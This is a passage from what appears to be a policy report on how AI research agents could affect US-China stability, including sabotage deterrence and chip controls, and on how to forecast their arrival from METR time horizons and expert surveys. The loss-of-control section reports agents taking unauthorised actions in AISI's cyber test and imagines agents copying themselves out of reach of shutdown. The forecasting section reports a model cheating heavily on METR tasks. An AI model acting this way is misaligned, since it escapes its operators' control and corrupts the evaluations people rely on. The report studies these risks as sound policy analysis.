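Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) are the best-known statements of the abrupt case. Pruet and colleagues cite both for the claim that rapid AI progress could make even a small initial lead decisive. The argument is that once agents automate AI R&D, each generation improves the next, and the leader soon has far more research capacity than anyone else. It can then develop new weapons faster than a rival can understand them, let alone copy them.

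RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* describes one form this could take. An AI system might find and exploit so many flaws in an enemy's networks that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike". People who expect advantages on this scale usually conclude that their own country must gain them first and guard its laboratories against spies.

Fearon objects that nuclear weapons would still limit what the leading country could do with its superiority, because it could not rely on a disarming strike. In Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even an outstanding defence industry would not give a country much ability to conquer or coerce North Korea.

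The objection is strong if "decisive" means able to conquer a major power, but weaker for wars in which the target has no nuclear weapons or the territory at stake isn't vital. Fearon accepts that early users of AI might seize such territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He still guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground.

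His view of cyber conflict is more mixed. If both sides can penetrate each other's systems, neither can trust its own equipment, which makes starting a war riskier. But a country that could clean its own networks and disable the enemy's at the same moment might briefly have a large advantage.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the possibility of a decisive advantage seriously, but conclude that rivals would never let anyone obtain it. In a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they write that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" instead of waiting for a rival to use superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at most intellectual work) against them.

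*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state could secretly degrade a rival's training runs and, if that failed, physically attack its data centres. Since every power knows this, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI.

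Mazarr, a RAND researcher, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious time to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could also block it. He and two colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

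Supporters could reply that spoiling one important training run requires hitting far fewer targets than destroying an industry. Such an attack would be easier to carry out and deny, but it might delay the leader by only a few months. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage. Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, points out in Kreps and colleagues that a state losing the race might gladly trade damage to its own weaker AI industry for damage to the leader's, like a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen.

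Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to strike first.

### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from the Cold War practices that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and would develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders as many options as possible, not to win the AGI race or slow it down.

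Mueller's earlier essay lists measures that would fit such a plan, including hiding, hardening and actively defending important sites, and spreading work across several places, some of them in allied countries. In the payoff table, such measures reduce the chance that sabotage works. If they make that chance 20% instead of 60% from the start, the lagging state does better to wait even when gains are abrupt.

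The main objection is that governments and companies have to pay for protection in advance, and that duplicate sites and strict security slow down their own research. There is also a lot to protect, since an attacker can target chip factories, power lines, software or staff. Mueller acknowledges that shielding most of these may achieve little if the attacker can attack the rest.

A rival that expects a decisive disadvantage may see the leader's new defences as a reason to attack before they are finished. The leader's ability to survive an attack would not help the rival, because the rival fears what the leader will do afterwards.

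Mazarr proposes a similar strategy but adds reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's progress closely, and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one side total dominance. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed, the steps could still be small and uneven, but there would be less time between them. A promise between rivals who distrust each other would also be hardest to keep if one of them did make a sudden leap.

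### How quickly rivals catch up

AISI found that open-weight models lag the frontier in cyber ability by four to seven months, which is short by military standards. But the comparison covers released models, and companies keep some of their strongest systems private. A rival seven months behind the best released models could therefore be considerably further behind the best unreleased ones.

Rivals can narrow the gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief saves the cost of training, but still needs enough chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading American model, yet China stays behind because it has less computing power.

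A developer can distill a stronger model without breaking into anyone's systems, by asking it a very large number of questions and training a weaker model on the answers. The developer can copy only what the stronger model reveals, so blocking suspicious accounts or withholding the model from the public slows distillation. Neither measure would stop a rival from stealing the research results themselves. A new cipher attack might fit in a few pages, but a thief who took the recipe for a better battery would still have to build a factory.

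For this reason, a country that trails in AI may not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to be a "fast follower" that lets American companies do the expensive pioneering, steals what it can, and then uses the technology more effectively. Sabotage would work against such a country by destroying research it hoped to copy.

Chip controls limit how large a model a rival can train and how many agents it can run. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent belongs to the government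 that sets the controls, so his estimate needs independent support. China may also have ordered few H200s because its laboratories could rent better chips abroad.

AsiaOne reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. It is too early to measure the effects, but Chinese laboratories may release new models less often as a result.

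Suppose each new model from a Chinese laboratory matches the leaders' models from 5 months earlier. With a release every 6 months, the laboratory's lag grows from 5 months to 11 before the next one, and averages 8. If the restrictions doubled the time between releases to 12 months, the lag would grow to 17 months and average 11, which is 3 months more. If the chip shortage also made the new models weaker, the lag would be longer still.

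Three months might matter a great deal in an abrupt race and very little in a gradual one. But controls that keep a rival behind also make it more like the lagging state in the table, which has more reason to consider sabotage because it has no hope of catching up.

Fast diffusion also has dangers. Pruet and colleagues point out that if important capabilities need very little computing power, small groups could develop destabilising weapons. If the capabilities instead need far more than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will have them, and other countries could become militarily irrelevant.

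### Research that outsiders cannot see

Large weapons programmes used to leave traces because governments hired specialists, built laboratories, bought unusual materials and tested prototypes in the open. Attempts at secrecy could also expose a programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission.

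When agents do the research, rivals can't spot a secret project by noticing that scientists have stopped publishing. Satellite photographs of a data centre and estimates of its electricity use don't reveal what its computers are working on, because an agent looking for a way to break a cipher uses the same chips, power and cooling as one that writes advertisements. Pruet and colleagues warn that a discovery inside a small data centre could be essentially impossible for an adversary to detect.

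Testing and production are harder to hide than research. An army still has to test a missile, and a factory that makes interceptors needs workers and materials. The risk of surprise is therefore greatest for codebreaking and cyber attack, which need little physical testing or production.

Intelligence agencies can look for new signs, such as a company suddenly cutting off its customers or a government taking over privately owned computers. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can produce, and how long its government would need to redirect that capacity in an emergency. Both figures would measure a country's capabilities rather than its current activities.

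Hidden research also makes arms control difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but to find out whether agents are designing weapons they would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that would make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. But a state that wanted to hide its research would have reason to run it on unmarked civilian machines.

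### Acting on a belief

A government that can't see its rival's progress has to act on what it believes. Suppose the lagging state in the payoff table doesn't know whether gains will be gradual or abrupt. Early sabotage looks better than waiting if it thinks abrupt gains are more than about 44% likely. If gains then turn out to be gradual, it has lost 34 points to prevent a loss of 10, and both countries have suffered because of a feared advantage that would never have existed.

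Belief in a first-mover advantage seems to affect which policies people favor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. An exercise can't establish what leaders would do in a real crisis, but skipping procedures would leave less time to find out whether the advantage was real.

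Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that a quick and open race could be more stable, because the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is. Miles Brundage replies that speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a government is likely to give up first if it thinks winning would bring a decisive advantage.

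For now, Chinese leaders may not see a reason for drastic action. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. That gives both governments some time, and Pruet and colleagues note that believing there is time to respond is itself stabilising.

### Losing control of one's own agents

A state could also harm itself and others by losing control of its AI agents. The agents might attack the wrong network, copy themselves to computers where nobody can switch them off, or pursue a goal their operators never intended. The unauthorised actions that agents took during AISI's cyber test were an early, small-scale example.

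This risk can encourage restraint. Suppose that the lagging state waits and that each country would lose 500 points if control were lost. The leader then does better to accept parity than to race if racing carries more than about a 2% chance of losing control when gains are gradual, or 17% when they are abrupt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control, when added to a model of the race, could create conditions for cooperation.

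The same risk of losing control can also encourage an attack. The lagging state would suffer from the accident too, so even with gradual gains it would prefer early sabotage once it thought that risk was above about 8%. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this argument without the numbers, on the grounds that a rival's very powerful AI threatens other countries' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it.

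Smaller failures could determine who benefits most from AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should compare the benefits that remain after accidents and misuse. Suppose the leader gains 100 points a year from its agents and loses 40 to accidents, while a more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 15. The rival's total overtakes the leader's just under seven years after the leader started.

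In a crisis, other governments may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* series included an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government whose agents had escaped would have good reason to warn its rivals quickly, but doing so would reveal what it had been building.

### Talks between the United States and China

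A direct line between governments could make such warnings easier. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence". The two countries also agreed on a channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

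The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

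Such a promise covers the decision to use force but not the research that comes before it. A country could keep the promise while thousands of agents searched for new weapons. The incident channel might do more to prevent an accidental war, particularly if both governments agreed in advance to report any agent that escaped its operators' control. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

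## How to forecast when such agents will arrive

The time the two governments have left to reach any further agreement depends on when agents will be able to do expert research on their own. To estimate that date, an analyst would normally define the milestone, extrapolate a trend towards it, model the research process behind the trend, collect other people's forecasts, compare them with the companies' own targets, and combine the results into a probability for each year.

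### Choosing the milestone

Forecasts can disagree because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an Automated Coder, meaning AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group also forecasts AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. OpenAI's automated AI researcher falls between the two, because it has to do more than write code but works only on AI and under human supervision.

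None of these is quite what the battery company needs to know, so it could instead forecast when an agent will pass a version of the company's own 80-in-100 test that uses month-long projects. That forecast could be checked against what happens, but nobody has measured progress towards passing such a test for long enough to show a trend. The company would have to use trends from programming and AI research and hope that battery research follows them.

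A forecast also needs an assumption about policy. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates don't account for any deliberate slowdown. The effect of a slowdown is hard to estimate. For example, in August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure computers, and within a week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on that class of model had fallen by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the fall.

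### What a time horizon measures

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

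An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers started each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

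The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to be more reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for several models, including these:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

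The intervals are wide for the newer models because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge them. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks in that set take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those, and the other 26 times were estimates.

METR updated the chart on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, which include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

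The doubling time depends on the start date chosen for the trend. In January, METR calculated 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new figure, about 110 days, lies between the last two. A forecaster who thinks the recent speed-up is temporary might prefer the long-run figure of 196 days.

### Turning a horizon into a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon after *t* months is today's horizon multiplied by 2 to the power of *t* divided by the doubling time. Setting that equal to a target and solving for *t* gives a simple formula:

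date = start + doubling time × log₂(target / current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. If the current horizon is 16 hours and the target is 167 hours (about a month of full-time work), the target is 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 24 months if it doubles every seven.

METR's latest figures imply an earlier arrival. Going from a 40-hour working week to 167 hours takes 2.1 doublings, or 7.4 months at the current pace. METR plots each model by its release date, so counting starts on 4 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the formula gives mid-April 2027. With a seven-month doubling time, it gives mid-November 2027.

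An agent that reached this target would still fail half of the month-long tasks. The battery company wants 80% success, and METR's 80% horizons have been roughly a quarter to a tenth as long as its 50% horizons. That adds 2 to 3.3 doublings, which moves the date from April 2027 to between November 2027 and April 2028. Requiring agents to complete year-long projects would add another 13 months.

The starting value can also be badly wrong. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. R&D World reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. With a four-month doubling time, they place the model more than 15 months short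 of the 167-hour target, five months short of it, or already past it.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If the human times were systematically wrong, the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the forecast arrival date by a little over four months, so it matters less than the choice of doubling time.

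Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises unevenly with the time they take people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast progress since 2024 may have come from models moving through this easier range, which the best models have now far exceeded.

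The largest problem is that a longer horizon on checkable tasks may not mean better judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent could therefore finish month-long programming tasks without qualifying as an automated researcher.

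Real work also differs from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks. If that ratio stayed constant, agents would reach any given time horizon on real work five doublings later than on the benchmark, or 18 months later at the current pace.

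### Extrapolating a success rate

Forecasters can also use figures from real work to estimate a date, but success rates need a different calculation because they can't keep doubling past 100%. OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. Forecasters often convert such rates to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Log-odds can rise in a straight line forever while the success rate approaches 100%.

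The log-odds were ln(0.23/0.77), or −1.21, in March and ln(0.46/0.54), or −0.16, in October, so they rose by about 0.15 a month. The line reaches a 90% success rate (log-odds of 2.20) around February 2028 and 99% (log-odds of 4.60) around the middle of 2029. Going from 90% to 99% takes about as long as going from 46% to 90%, although the gain in percentage points is much smaller.

This is only an illustration. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so we can't tell from these two whether the line is the right shape. Researchers also changed the tasks they gave agents. Suppose they chose easier tasks in October, and the agents in March would have finished 28% of those tasks rather than 23%. The line would then reach 90% in July 2028 and 99% in the spring of 2030.

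The method soon gives doubtful results when applied to OpenAI's figures for longer tasks. The success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. A line through those points rises faster than the line for shorter tasks, and by the end of 2027 agents would be more reliable on the longer tasks. That would be strange unless researchers delegated only the easiest long tasks. Some requests may also be impossible or too vague for any agent to satisfy, and if these make up 3% of the total, the success rate will never reach 99%.

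### Modelling the research process

Neither calculation accounts for agents speeding up the research that produces better agents. If agents do speed it up, the trend should bend upwards. A model of the research process can estimate by how much, based on researchers' labour, computing power and an assumption about how much harder it gets to find new ideas.

Cotra starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be more than twice as fast as before, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

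Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these are about equally important, so the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour if nothing else changes. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast. As the easy ideas run out, researchers need a larger speed-up to keep the same pace, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12, though such reports are often unreliable.

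The square root has a large effect on the answer. The speed-up in algorithms equals the speed-up in labour raised to some power, and Cotra uses 0.5. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, researchers must then be working about six times as fast. A power of 0.7 would give 3.7 times, and 0.3 would give 21. Doubling the labour again by adding agents would make algorithms improve 62% faster at 0.7, but only 23% faster at 0.3, because a shortage of computers would hold up experiments.

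If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far. This partly supports the extrapolation, but a bottleneck may not be visible until progress reaches it.

### The AI Futures Project's three methods

The AI Futures Project uses a more detailed model, which it updated in mid-2026. The model estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. It then simulates when a leading company will reach that amount, accounting for AI's help with research along the way. The forecasters estimate the requirement in three ways, and each forecaster averages the results using their own weights.

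One of these methods uses METR's time horizons. Its main weakness is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will be faster than the last. Going from 40 hours to 4,000 (about two years of work) takes 24 months if every doubling takes 3.6 months, but only 18 months if each doubling after the first takes 10% less time than the one before.

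Another method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to estimate when it will reach the level that the forecasters think would accompany an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

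The forecasters give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simple version of this method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the uplift would reach 20 in the spring of 2028.

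The required uplift hardly affects the date. Raising it from 20 to 32, as the full model does, adds less than four months. The other two inputs matter much more, as the table shows for a required uplift of 20:

| Current uplift | Months needed if it doubles every 3.6 months | Months needed if it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound on the uplift. It comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an April survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well have overestimated the uplift.

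All three methods gave similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods differ only in how they set the requirement. The same model then turns each requirement into a date, so an error in the assumed growth of effective compute would affect all three dates. The forecasters also admit that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

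Their published medians are still years apart. In the first update of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The mid-2026 update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, got a 70% chance by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035 from the model. He considered these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

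The step from Automated Coder to researcher depends partly on research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at this on tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff rejected every evaluation that models designed. These results are hard to reconcile unless taste is much easier to acquire where answers are easy to check. Halstead allows for unknown delays by requiring the step from coder to researcher to take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations.

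### Panels and markets

People who answer surveys or use forecasting platforms can consider evidence that no model includes, such as office politics or a looming chip shortage. The result is a range of opinion or a probability, often without the reasoning behind it.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of several hundred people, including AI scientists, company staff, economists and forecasters with strong records. In the first results, from November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030 in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a 28% chance to a slow scenario. These forecasts predate the proofs and cyber results of 2026, so a current forecast should give them less weight than the panel's newer rounds.

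Questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus also need careful reading. One of its best-known questions about general AI requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car from written instructions. A research agent that works entirely on a computer could arrive years before such a system, so the median forecast may be much too late for an analyst worried about codebreaking.

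Forecasts on narrower questions can supply one input to a calculation. In March 2026, traders betting play money on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the median at just under four months, with an 18% chance of less than three months and a 5% chance of more than seven. Using those probabilities in the formula instead of a single doubling time gives a range of dates. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, agents would reach the 167-hour target in about six months if the horizon doubled every three months, and in about 14 months if it doubled every seven.

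Individual forecasters can also give percentiles. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median because progress might have sped up. By March the forecast already looked too low, and the reported working week is at its 80th percentile.

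Experts who see the same evidence may still disagree. Participants in CSET's workshop on automated AI research started from different assumptions about how that research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement. Averaging experts' forecasts can hide such splits. If half of a panel expects these agents in 2028 and the other half expects them in 2045, the average is a date that almost no one on the panel expects.

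### Company targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set target dates for both the research intern and the automated researcher (reported by The Information). OpenAI announced the intern on time, in September 2026, and reports strong progress towards its March 2028 target for the automated researcher. Other leaders have been less specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, for example, said in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away" (quoted in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

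Companies know about unreleased models and planned data centres, so their targets contain information that outsiders don't have. But a target is not a median forecast, because managers may set an ambitious date to motivate staff or attract investors. OpenAI will also decide for itself whether its system counts as an automated researcher.

The success of the intern goal should therefore raise an outsider's confidence in the March 2028 target only moderately. Suppose an analyst gives that target a 50% chance. The analyst also thinks OpenAI is 90% likely to announce an intern on time if it is on course for 2028, and 60% likely if it isn't, because the definition is loose. The announcement then raises the chance from 50% to 60%. If the definition were strict enough that a company off course had only a 20% chance of meeting it, the chance would rise to 82%.

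The time horizon gives a rough check on OpenAI's target of March 2028, which is 18 months after GPT-6 Astra's release. By then, the 50% horizon would be about 1,280 hours (nearly eight months of work) if it doubles every 3.6 months, or about 240 hours (six weeks) if it doubles every seven months. The target looks plausible at the faster rate and rather optimistic at the slower one, if the agents' judgment improves as fast as their time horizon.

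### Combining the estimates

The usual way to combine forecasts is to choose some dates, write down the probability that each method gives for each date, and take a weighted average. Averaging the dates themselves doesn't work, because someone who gives a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives has no average date. The table uses invented values for an automated AI researcher:

| Method | Weight | Chance by March 2028 | Chance by end of 2030 |
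|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Research models | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Panels and markets | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| Company targets | 15% | 60% | 90% |
| Weighted average | | 41% | 74% |

If the probability rises steadily between the two dates, it passes 50% around the end of 2028. A ministry should also plan for earlier and later arrival, since different preparations make sense in each case. In this example, the researcher has a 41% chance of arriving within the next 16 months and a 26% chance of not having arrived by 2031.

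The rows aren't independent, since METR's horizons influence the research models, the panels and probably the companies, so agreement among the four methods shouldn't make the analyst four times as confident. The analyst could test the result by leaving out one row at a time. Without the panels and markets, for example, the chance by March 2028 rises to 48%.

### The delay before a capability reaches the field

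All these dates concern research ability, and most of them concern research on AI. The delay before a result reaches the field needs a separate estimate. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions may not respond to new technology any faster as AI speeds up. They also think rapid progress could prompt reforms, so the delay might shrink.

The cases already described suggest rough delays between a finished discovery and its use: days for an attack through a software flaw, about 11 months for an emergency vaccine, and four to eight years for a new battery in drones.

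The analyst then has to combine the uncertainty about this delay with the uncertainty about the arrival date. Suppose agents capable of expert battery research are equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2034, and the drones then take two, four or eight years, also with equal chances. Adding the middle values gives 2034, but only four of the nine possible combinations put the drones in service by then, and the median is 2036. The median is later because the longest delay is four years above the middle value while the shortest is only two years below it, and the arrival dates are spaced the same way.

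This calculation assumes that an early arrival doesn't change the delay. An early arrival might lengthen the delay, because factories and ministries would have had less time to prepare, or shorten it, because the agents could help with testing and production. The calculation also counts the delay from too late a date for anything that today's agents can already speed up. Where they already do most of the work, as in the search for flaws in Linux, an analyst should count from now rather than from the arrival of an automated researcher.

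## How arrival forecasts are disputed and checked

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence disagree by more than ten years about when AI will be able to do expert research. The forecast of Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, shifted by most of that range within a few months. In an earlier interview with the Limitless Podcast, Patel gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040. At the start of 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

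Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning that AI improves AI in an accelerating loop until it is more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In the same debate, Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year.

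If Erdil's two figures described the same event, its chance would be about 10% a year until the end of 2028 and about 4% a year from then until 2040. Erdil seems to think that the loop will either take off soon or not at all, and that if it never does, automation has to come by slower means.

### Clean tests and messy work

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is probably the best evidence for an early arrival date, but it concerns well-defined tasks. News reports easily leave out that qualification. AP (2026), for instance, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

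Much useful research is what participants in CSET's workshop called "messy". The instructions are vague, the work depends on a lot of context or on other people, and success is hard to measure. Making a battery cell survive 2,000 charging cycles is fairly clean, whereas finding out why customers' cells fail sooner than the laboratory's is messy. Toner and colleagues point out that AI evaluations contain very few messy tasks, because clean ones are easier to write and mark.

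Patel answers that results in AI research are easier to measure than in most fields. A company can hide some text from a model during training and then measure how well the model predicts it, so an agent that tries a new training method soon gets a score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is finding measures an agent can't game. Patel replies that other measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text up to 1700 can work out general relativity. These would be hard to game, but they would be slow and expensive compared with predicting hidden text, and an agent needs quick scores to try thousands of ideas.

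Wu also thinks Patel underrates the work of producing training data. Patel and a Princeton student tested part of this by comparing datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and model-generated text, neither of which requires expertise outside machine learning. If these results hold, agents that are good at machine learning could do this work too. But the study covered public text datasets, and filtering can't supply data that nobody has collected, such as missing measurements of ageing batteries.

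### A lasting acceleration or a single jump

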